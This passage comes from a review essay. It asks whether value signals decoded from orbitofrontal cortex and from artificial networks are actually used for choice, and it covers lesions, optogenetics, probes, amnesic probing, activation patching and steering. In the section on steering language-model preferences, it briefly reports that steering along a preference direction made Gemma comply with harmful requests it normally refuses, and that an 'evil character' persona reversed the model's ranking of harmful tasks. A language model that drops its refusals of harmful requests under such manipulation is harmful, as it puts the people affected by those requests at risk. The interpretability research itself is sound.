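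The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain, and analysed four birds in which they had destroyed more than 80% of it. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. At that rate, 97% of the lost activity would return within 12 hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day. This suggests that silencing Nif disrupts the song by depriving HVC of excitation, not by removing necessary instructions.

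Otchy and colleagues call a region "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but not its information, and "instructive" if it supplies essential information or computation. The evidence for a permissive role is stronger in the birds than in the rats. The researchers didn't record from the areas that receive signals from the rats' motor cortex, so they couldn't rule out a backup that could take over without practice.

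The optogenetics pioneer Karl Deisseroth said he wasn't surprised that temporary and permanent interventions have different effects, since any manipulation may reveal only part of the picture (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*). Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) similarly warn in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that causal experiments can be hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. They add that each method has its own strengths and limitations.

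The same problem could affect the OFC experiments. Silencing the OFC's projection to the striatum made rats choose less consistently. This could be because the striatum lost information about the offers, or because the sudden loss of excitation made it work badly. Temporary disruption is a less convincing explanation for why monkeys with OFC lesions have lasting trouble adjusting to a food they have just eaten their fill of.

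### Distinguishing lost information from lost excitation

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, proposed a three-stage test and tried it on the primary visual cortex of 13 mice. The mice had to detect faint visual patterns. The researchers first used light to silence the area on a third of trials, and the mice detected far fewer patterns on those trials. The researchers then left the light on throughout each session for six days, and the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. When the researchers went back to silencing the area on a third of trials, the deficit returned.

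If the area were merely permissive, the mice should have coped with brief silencing once other areas had adjusted. Performance didn't drop at the start of each day of continuous silencing, as it should have if those adjustments had worn off between sessions, when the light was off. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and switch to other circuits when they lose it.

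The silencing was incomplete. In separate recordings, continuous light reduced firing by about 76%. The mice might therefore have learned to respond to weaker signals from the visual cortex when every signal was weak, and stopped when most signals were strong again. If so, they were still using information from the visual cortex, and the experiment doesn't show that they had a backup.

Applying this test to the OFC could help determine whether the mice that chose erratically had lost information or only excitation, but it couldn't show which information they had lost.

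### Movement, motivation and unnatural activity

An intervention may also affect something other than the decision. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* gives the example of a manipulation that makes rodents press a lever less often for cocaine. The manipulation could be changing their attention, their motivation or how they process the drug, and counting lever presses can't show which.

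A more detailed prediction can rule out some of these explanations. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, silencing the superior colliculus made monkeys take longer to judge motion. The delay was longer when the motion was weaker, whereas slower eye movements should have caused a similar delay on every trial. For the weakest motion, the delay was about five times as long as in a simple eye movement task. The researchers infer that the monkeys needed more evidence before committing to an answer.

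When researchers stimulate the OFC or another area, the effects may also come from connected areas. In 2006, Hanks and colleagues found that stimulating LIP slightly biased monkeys' judgements of motion and changed their response times. Katz and colleagues noted that the current could have activated connected areas, and that the results fit several explanations other than evidence accumulation. Jeurissen and colleagues later described the timing changes as consistent with a change in the evidence signal.

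Current can also make neurons fire together in combinations that never occur naturally. Such a pattern may have no effect on the rest of the brain, or may disrupt it in ways that reveal little about normal function. But artificial activity can also act like a natural signal. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an experiment in which monkeys could decline to judge a motion stimulus and take a small, certain reward instead. A weak current in MT biased their judgements without reducing their overall confidence. Its effect resembled a change in the visual motion, plus a little extra noise.

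### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a perfectly targeted lesion may not reveal what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a chip used in early video game consoles. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for one or two of the games.

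The transistors belong to circuits that perform simple operations, such as adding binary numbers. A game fails if it needs the operation that the missing transistor supports. If only Donkey Kong fails, an experimenter might call the transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor", but testing a different set of games would produce a different map of which games need which transistors.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from chips in many ways, including their ability to reorganise after damage. That ability makes lesions harder to interpret in brains than in chips. They also suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. The juice task is simpler than a video game, but a monkey still has to recognise the colours, remember which juice each one stands for, estimate the amounts, compare the offers and move its eyes. A monkey that lost any of these abilities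 would choose badly.

### Was value the part that mattered?

Silencing the OFC removes all the signals it carries, including those for the identity of the juice, the animal's choice, recent rewards and the current stage of the task. If choices then become less consistent, the result does not show that the animal had been using value, even if the experimenter has ruled out every distant effect and movement problem.

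If the OFC supplied only the identity of each offer, as in the lookup-table example, silencing it would impair choices as much as removing a value signal would. Comparing the deficit with a detailed model can narrow the possibilities, as it did when silencing the OFC in rats weakened the influence of older outcomes but not the latest one. But several signals in the OFC could contribute to the same step in a model.

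### An experiment that changes only value

A more decisive experiment would change the value signal without changing the rest of the activity. The experimenters would measure how each OFC neuron's firing changes with the value of juice A. Let **a** be the list of changes that normally accompanies one extra unit of value. On randomly chosen trials, while the monkey considers its options, they would add a multiple of **a**, d × **a**, to the population's activity, so that some neurons fire more and others less.

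If the monkey uses this signal to choose, it should act as if juice A were worth more. Let one unit of value be the value of one drop of juice B. Offered one drop of A, the monkey should be indifferent when the number of drops of B is

qB = ρ + kd

ρ is the usual relative value, and k is the fraction of the imposed change that reaches the decision. If the choice depended entirely on this signal, k would be 1. If the monkey averaged the OFC's estimate with an equally weighted estimate from another region, k would be 0.5. If the monkey didn't use the OFC's estimate, k would be 0. The table shows the predictions for k = 1, ρ = 2 and η = 2.

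| Imposed change in the value of A (d) | Drops of B at indifference | Chance of choosing one drop of A over two of B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| +0.5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| +1 | 3.0 | 79% |

Noise, confusion or a general loss of function would be unlikely to produce a graded shift in choices that reverses when the imposed change reverses. The shift should leave the steepness of the choice curve the same.

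The experiment would also need control patterns of the same size. Suppose the value pattern changes four neurons by +2, +1, −1 and −2 spikes per second. A control pattern could change the same neurons by +1, −2, +2 and −1. The two patterns contain the same set of changes, but the control adds nothing to the value signal, because

(2 × 1) + (1 × −2) + (−1 × 2) + (−2 × −1) = 0

If the value pattern and the control pattern shifted choices equally, the value signal couldn't be the reason. If only the value pattern shifted them, the control might have failed just because it was unnatural. The experimenters should therefore also use patterns that the OFC itself produces. Adding the pattern for the value of juice B should lower ρ, and adding a pattern for a variable unrelated to value should leave ρ unchanged. Adding the pattern for juice A after the monkey has chosen can't affect that choice, but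 it might affect what the monkey learns from the outcome.

Experimenters tested part of this prediction by stimulating the OFC with a 50 μA current, which shifted choices towards the juice with the wider value range. But the current excited many kinds of neurons at once, and the experimenters couldn't set the size of the change in value or compare the effect with that of a matched control pattern.

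### What stands in the way

The first obstacle is controlling enough neurons individually. Experimenters can use light to record and stimulate chosen neurons in the same animal, but Li and colleagues found that blue light falls below 20% of its intensity half a millimetre into the cortex. The OFC lies on the underside of the frontal lobe, so light would have to reach it through an implant. Optogenetics has also been less effective in monkeys than in rodents. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* notes that directly inhibiting neurons with light had produced only small behavioural effects in macaques.

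The circuit may also change the pattern the experimenter imposes, since each stimulated neuron excites or inhibits others. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes producing patterns consistent with a circuit's natural activity as an emerging challenge. The experimenter would have to record the resulting activity as well as the stimulation delivered. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* adds that stimulation must have a significant effect on the rest of the circuit. If the change in activity did not spread beyond the OFC, a null result would be weak evidence about whether the monkey normally uses the signal.

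Isolating value would be difficult even with perfect control of every neuron. Experimenters could remove the overlap between the value pattern and the patterns for other variables, such as choice, attention or movement, only if they had measured those variables. They would also need to update the value pattern during the trial as the OFC's code for the offer changed.

Finally, the monkey might learn to discount the artificial signal if it led to disappointing choices. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns that any manipulation can shift the brain into a new state. The experimenters should therefore stimulate on only a small share of trials and check whether the effect fades, as the bias did after LIP was silenced.

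Mice may be more practical to start with, since they can learn the juice task and researchers have more genetic tools for controlling their neurons. However, value neurons in mouse OFC are organised by the side an offer is on, not by the type of juice. Raising the value signal for the left-hand offer should make a mouse choose left more often, but so would a bias towards moving left. To distinguish these two effects, experimenters could sometimes require the mouse to lick right to accept an offer on the left.

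## What do probes of artificial networks add?

Researchers who work with artificial neural networks also want to know whether a network uses the information they can decode from it. They have far better tools for this than neuroscientists do, because they can record every unit exactly, change any unit's activity by a chosen amount, and rerun the same input with nothing else altered. Even so, they have found that being able to decode information from a network is a poor guide to whether the network uses it.

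### How a probe works

An artificial network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it, transforms the result and passes it on. A language model is a network trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a text. For each word of the input, every layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit.

To train a probe, a researcher runs many texts through the network, saves the activity in one layer, and labels each text with the variable of interest. Like the linear decoders that neuroscientists fit to OFC recordings, a linear probe predicts that variable from a weighted sum:

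v̂ = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activities, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only w and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, then tests the probe on new texts.

### High accuracy without use

A probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict the tags. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

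A linear probe correctly predicted the real part-of-speech tags 97.2% of the time and the random tags 71.2% of the time. Hewitt and Liang call this 26.0-point difference the probe's selectivity. A more flexible probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the extra layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

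The control task addresses the problem of a decoder that works as a lookup table. An experimenter could adapt it to OFC by giving each picture a random value and checking whether a decoder learns the random values as accurately as the real ones. But the control has to resemble the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's tag.

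Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a language model's activity from one point in its reasoning would help it solve a problem. Activity from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among examples from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where, as with choice probability, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

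Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others trained on the same number of ordinary examples. They then probed both kinds of network for tense using new sentences. In the simplest design, the probe was 82.2% accurate for the network trained only on the past tense and 82.4% for the other, where chance was 50%.

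Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the researchers started with random ones instead, both accuracies fell to about 61%. In another test, the answer depended only on the first letter of a string, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. It did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information that the task doesn't require.

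### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing it should change the network's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the part of the activity that the probe relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the calculation is

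h′ = h − (w · h)w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), then w · h = 3 and h′ = (0.6, −0.8). The probe's weighted sum is now zero. Other directions may carry the same property, so the researchers trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered activity to the stage of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

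| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues' probe could tell where phrases began more accurately than the 59.3% it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information didn't harm the network's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy didn't predict how much removing a property would harm performance, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

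The researchers had altered only BERT's final layer, so earlier layers might already have used phrase boundaries. In this test, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

Removal can also take away too much. To check for this, the researchers gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its last stage. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but only to 74% for the grammatical links between words, where removal had taken out 738 directions. Removing that many random directions was enough to reduce accuracy to 12%.

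The closest experiment in OFC would erase value and leave every other signal intact, which silencing can't do.

### Swapping activity and pushing it

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activity during that sentence, then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum and substitutes the saved activity. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

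Swapping a whole component changes every variable it carries. Researchers can instead swap the activity along a single direction v of length 1:

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Here h_A is the saved activity and h_B is the activity it modifies. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding the directions that, when swapped, best produce the output a theory predicts.

Steering doesn't need a second input. The researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activity, often the direction given by a probe's weights:

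h′ = h + cw

If w is a value direction, adding cw to the network's activity should make an option more attractive when c is positive and less attractive when c is negative. This is close to the ideal experiment for OFC. However, the added pattern may differ from the change that normally accompanies higher value, because a probe also uses its weights to cancel unrelated activity. Suppose one unit carries value plus interference, h1 = v + n, and another carries only the interference, h2 = n. The best probe is h1 − h2. Steering along it raises the first unit and lowers the second, but a real increase in value would raise only the first.

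### When a patch opens an unused route

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping activity along a direction can produce the predicted output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, x, to its output. Its three hidden units have the activities (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always silent. Only the third passes the signal from input to output.

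Suppose the current input is 1, and the researcher replaces the activity along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines the first two units equally, with the activity along v from an input of 5. The activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the swap transfers information from the first unit, which the network ignores, to the second, which is normally silent. But 5 is also the output expected if v normally carried the input to the output.

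The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". To answer, it uses information about which name came first. Distributed alignment search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry this information. Swapping activity along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, measured in log-odds. But swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. A whole-layer swap leaves the layer in a state that it reaches naturally, so it doesn't activate a dormant direction.

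As a further check, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, and the effect fell from 47% to 14%. They also tested a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Swapping activations along that direction reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, and the reduction was still 128% after the same check. The illusion therefore doesn't affect every patching result.

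In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also point out that the check can reject a correct answer. In the copying network, swapping the third unit alone changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. They calculate that the output would reach only 1.8 if the part of this direction that can't affect the output were removed.

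That figure depends on not rescaling what is left of the direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in this small network can affect its single output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, a better result than the correct direction gives. So the check can't separate the two directions in the copying network, although it may still be useful in a larger one.

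Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the swap changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argued that a partial shift matters because several components usually contribute to an answer.

Researchers still use distributed alignment search, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of interpreting networks, includes it. But a successful swap may not identify a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that the usual measure of success depends on different variables occupying separate activity, an assumption that may not hold in real networks. If a network has mixed selectivity, several accounts of what it computes could pass the same test.

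### Reward errors in a language model

Some researchers have looked in artificial networks for signals that resemble those in the brain's reward system. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 3 70B play a simple game. On each round, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to earn a reward. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its input.

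The researchers looked for the temporal-difference error, which extends the learning rule described earlier by including the value of the next state:

δ = R + γ max Q(next) − Q(current)

Here γ sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9 and an action currently valued at 0.5 earns nothing but leads to a state where the best action is worth 1, then δ = 0.4 and the action's value should rise.

To separate mixed signals, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Setting it to zero made Llama earn less and made its choices fit the learning model less well. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not worsen the fit.

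The researchers chose the best match from many features, which would inflate its correlation, but the intervention gives independent evidence that the feature matters. The control is weaker than it looks, because a feature that is rarely active would have little effect when set to zero, whatever it represents. A control feature about as active as the chosen one would be more informative.

In another task, Llama predicted the moves of a simulated agent crossing a grid. Removing four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's errors made the predictions clearly worse. In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama had to predict the next item in a random walk around a network of linked items. Removing a temporal-difference feature reduced its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. These features may therefore help with prediction in general, including predicting rewards.

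In the random walk, a linear decoder could also identify the items that linked one cluster to another, although Llama didn't need this information to predict the next item.

### Units that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define value as the probability that a model's answer will be correct. They trained a probe to predict this from the model's activity and ranked the units by the size of the probe's weights. The top 1% of units predicted success about as well as the whole layer, although predictions made before the model began its answer were only moderately accurate.

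Removing these "value neurons" cut one model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random units left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. In the one layer where the researchers also tested recall of facts, removing the value neurons barely changed accuracy on one test and raised it slightly on another.

The deficit is large enough to raise doubt that it came from losing a value signal. A model that lost only its estimate of success should misjudge its chances, but it isn't obvious why it should fail nearly every problem. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and note that the selected units may overlap with units that have unusually large activity. Removing those could damage many computations. Slightly raising the selected units' activity would be a better test, because if they carry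 a value signal, the model should become more confident without getting more answers wrong.

Even when removing units causes a selective deficit, the result shows what those units help a model do, but not which variables they carry. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, removing units important for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks such as arithmetic or social reasoning by less than 0.5%.

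### Steering a model's choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran the closest parallel to the juice experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered two language models pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which task each model completed. From these choices they estimated a utility for every task, much as neuroscientists estimate relative values from a monkey's choices. They trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activity at the end of each task's description.

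In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the researchers left entire topics out of training. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain the accuracy.

The researchers also changed a task's value without changing its content, as experimenters do when they let an animal drink until it is no longer thirsty. Gemma's probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When they instructed the model to play an evil character, the order reversed. The probe trained on the separate text representation kept the original order.

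To test whether the probe's direction affected choices, the researchers steered Gemma by adding the direction to its activity for one task and subtracting it from its activity for the other. As they varied the steering strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They presented each pair in both orders, so a bias towards the first or second task can't explain the result. They report steering results only for Gemma.

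The probe generalised best in layer 32, but steering had its largest effect in layer 23 and little effect outside layers 17 to 26. A researcher who steered only in the layer where the probe generalised best would therefore have found little effect. The later layers may hold a clear copy of the value signal after it has influenced the choice.

Steering with probes that decode about equally well can also change choices by very different amounts. An earlier post about Gemma, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported a correlation of 0.82 on new topics, but steering shifted choices by only about 17% on a set of borderline tasks. The steering tests differed, so the two effects aren't directly comparable, but the correlations didn't predict the difference between them.

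Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction represents how favourable a task is to the model. The evidence that it affects choices in Gemma is strong. But steering may have changed more than the tasks' value, because steering along the same direction also made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The direction might carry a more general signal for going ahead with something. A quantitative test would help separate these possibilities. If steering raised a task's value by one unit of utility, the model should choose that task as often as it chooses an unsteered task worth one unit more.

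*Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that the log-odds of a preference change roughly linearly with steering strength at first, but not at large strengths. Under the logistic model of choice, log-odds should also change linearly when value changes steadily, so the effects of weaker steering are easier to interpret as changes in value.

Steering can also change how consistent choices are without changing which option the model favours. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) examined preferences for word orders such as "men and women" over "women and men". A probe could decode the strength of these preferences, but steering along its direction mainly strengthened or weakened the model's existing preferences instead of pushing every language towards the same order. In the juice task, this would look more like a change in choice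 steepness (η) than in relative value (ρ).

### Networks that model economic choice

Other researchers build networks to work out how OFC might produce choices. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 networks on five tasks, including choices between different amounts of two goods and between goods offered one after the other. As in the cortex, each unit either excited or inhibited the others. The networks learned from rewards and chose the best offer on more than 90% of trials.

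All 20 networks developed units that resembled the offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells in monkeys. This is less surprising than finding value signals in Llama, because training also required the networks to predict future reward, so they had to encode value whether or not they used it to choose.

The researchers then cut all the recurrent connections, through which the units influence one another. An experimenter recording from the damaged networks could still decode value, even though the circuit that compared values was gone and the networks could no longer choose.

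The networks stored relative values in the connections that carried information about the offers into the network. Across 50 more networks, each trained with a different value for one good, the strength of these connections explained 84% of the variation in the relative value inferred from choices (ρ). If OFC works the same way, changing its inputs should shift ρ, while disturbing its internal connections should mainly make choices less consistent.

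Other networks trained on offers in which quantity and probability never varied together. They still chose well between new combinations of quantity and probability, so they had not just memorised the training offers.

Silencing excitatory chosen value units reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing excitatory choice units. This suggests that chosen value signals supported the choice in these networks, even though such signals can look like a by-product of choosing. Silencing units that became less active as value rose also impaired performance on every task.

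Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, designed a network that turns an object's features into a value. One layer represents the features and the next combines them. A decoder could recover the features even though the network was built to compute value. So if experimenters can decode an animal's situation in a task from OFC, that doesn't count against OFC having a role in valuation.

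For choices between two options, Pessiglione and Daunizeau added recurrent connections that let the network hold the values of the previous and current options at the same time. Removing units then made its preferences intransitive, so that it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers have seen the same inconsistency in people with OFC damage.

The lesions had this effect because they changed an option's value by different amounts depending on whether it came first or second. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 when they come first, but a lesion lowers each value by 0.5 when the option comes second. Then A beats B when A comes first (3.0 to 2.3), B beats C when B comes first (2.8 to 2.1), and C beats A when C comes first (2.6 to 2.5).

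Random values would produce intransitive preferences in 25% of sets of three choices. The lesioned networks exceeded this rate after losing more than 70% of the units that combine features. The rate dropped to zero when they lost all of these units, because they then valued every option equally. Pessiglione and Daunizeau compared the values directly and did not simulate the choices. With realistic noise in the choice itself, networks without these units would choose at random and be intransitive about 25% of the time.

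The model shows that damage to a value signal could cause the patients' inconsistency, but it doesn't establish that this is the actual cause. Its designers added the second value partly to explain this deficit. The model also makes a more specific prediction, that people with partial OFC damage should sometimes reverse their choice when the same two options appear in the opposite order.

### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

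Some questions are easier to answer in an artificial network than in a brain because researchers have complete access to the network. Makelov and colleagues could calculate from GPT-2's weights that at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of activity in the layer they studied have no effect on its output. Nobody knows which patterns of OFC activity have no effect on the rest of the brain. If there are many, a stimulation pattern fitted to value could combine a part that has no effect with a part that activates a normally inactive pathway. Monkeys might then choose as if a juice had gained value, even though the brain doesn't normally use that pattern as a value signal.

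Feedback is also easier to rule out. In a standard language model, a layer's activity for one word can't depend on later layers' activity for the same word, so a signal in an early layer can't be feedback from a decision made in a later one. The brain's two-way connections make such feedback possible.

The network's weights don't change during a test either, so it can't slowly learn to work around a lesion, as an animal can. But a lesion that has no effect can still mislead researchers. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over as soon as another part is disabled.

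Findings from an artificial network may not hold for the brain. The 20 networks that Battista and colleagues trained all reached similar solutions, but they shared a design and a training method, and OFC may have reached a different solution. Networks help neuroscientists more directly by letting them test their methods, as researchers tested lesions on the simulated microprocessor. In the trained choice networks, for example, the researchers know that the inputs compute value and the recurrent connections compare it. Neuroscientists could record from a small sample of the units, measure choice probabilities, silence part of the network and stimulate the rest imprecisely, then see which of these methods leads them to the right answer.
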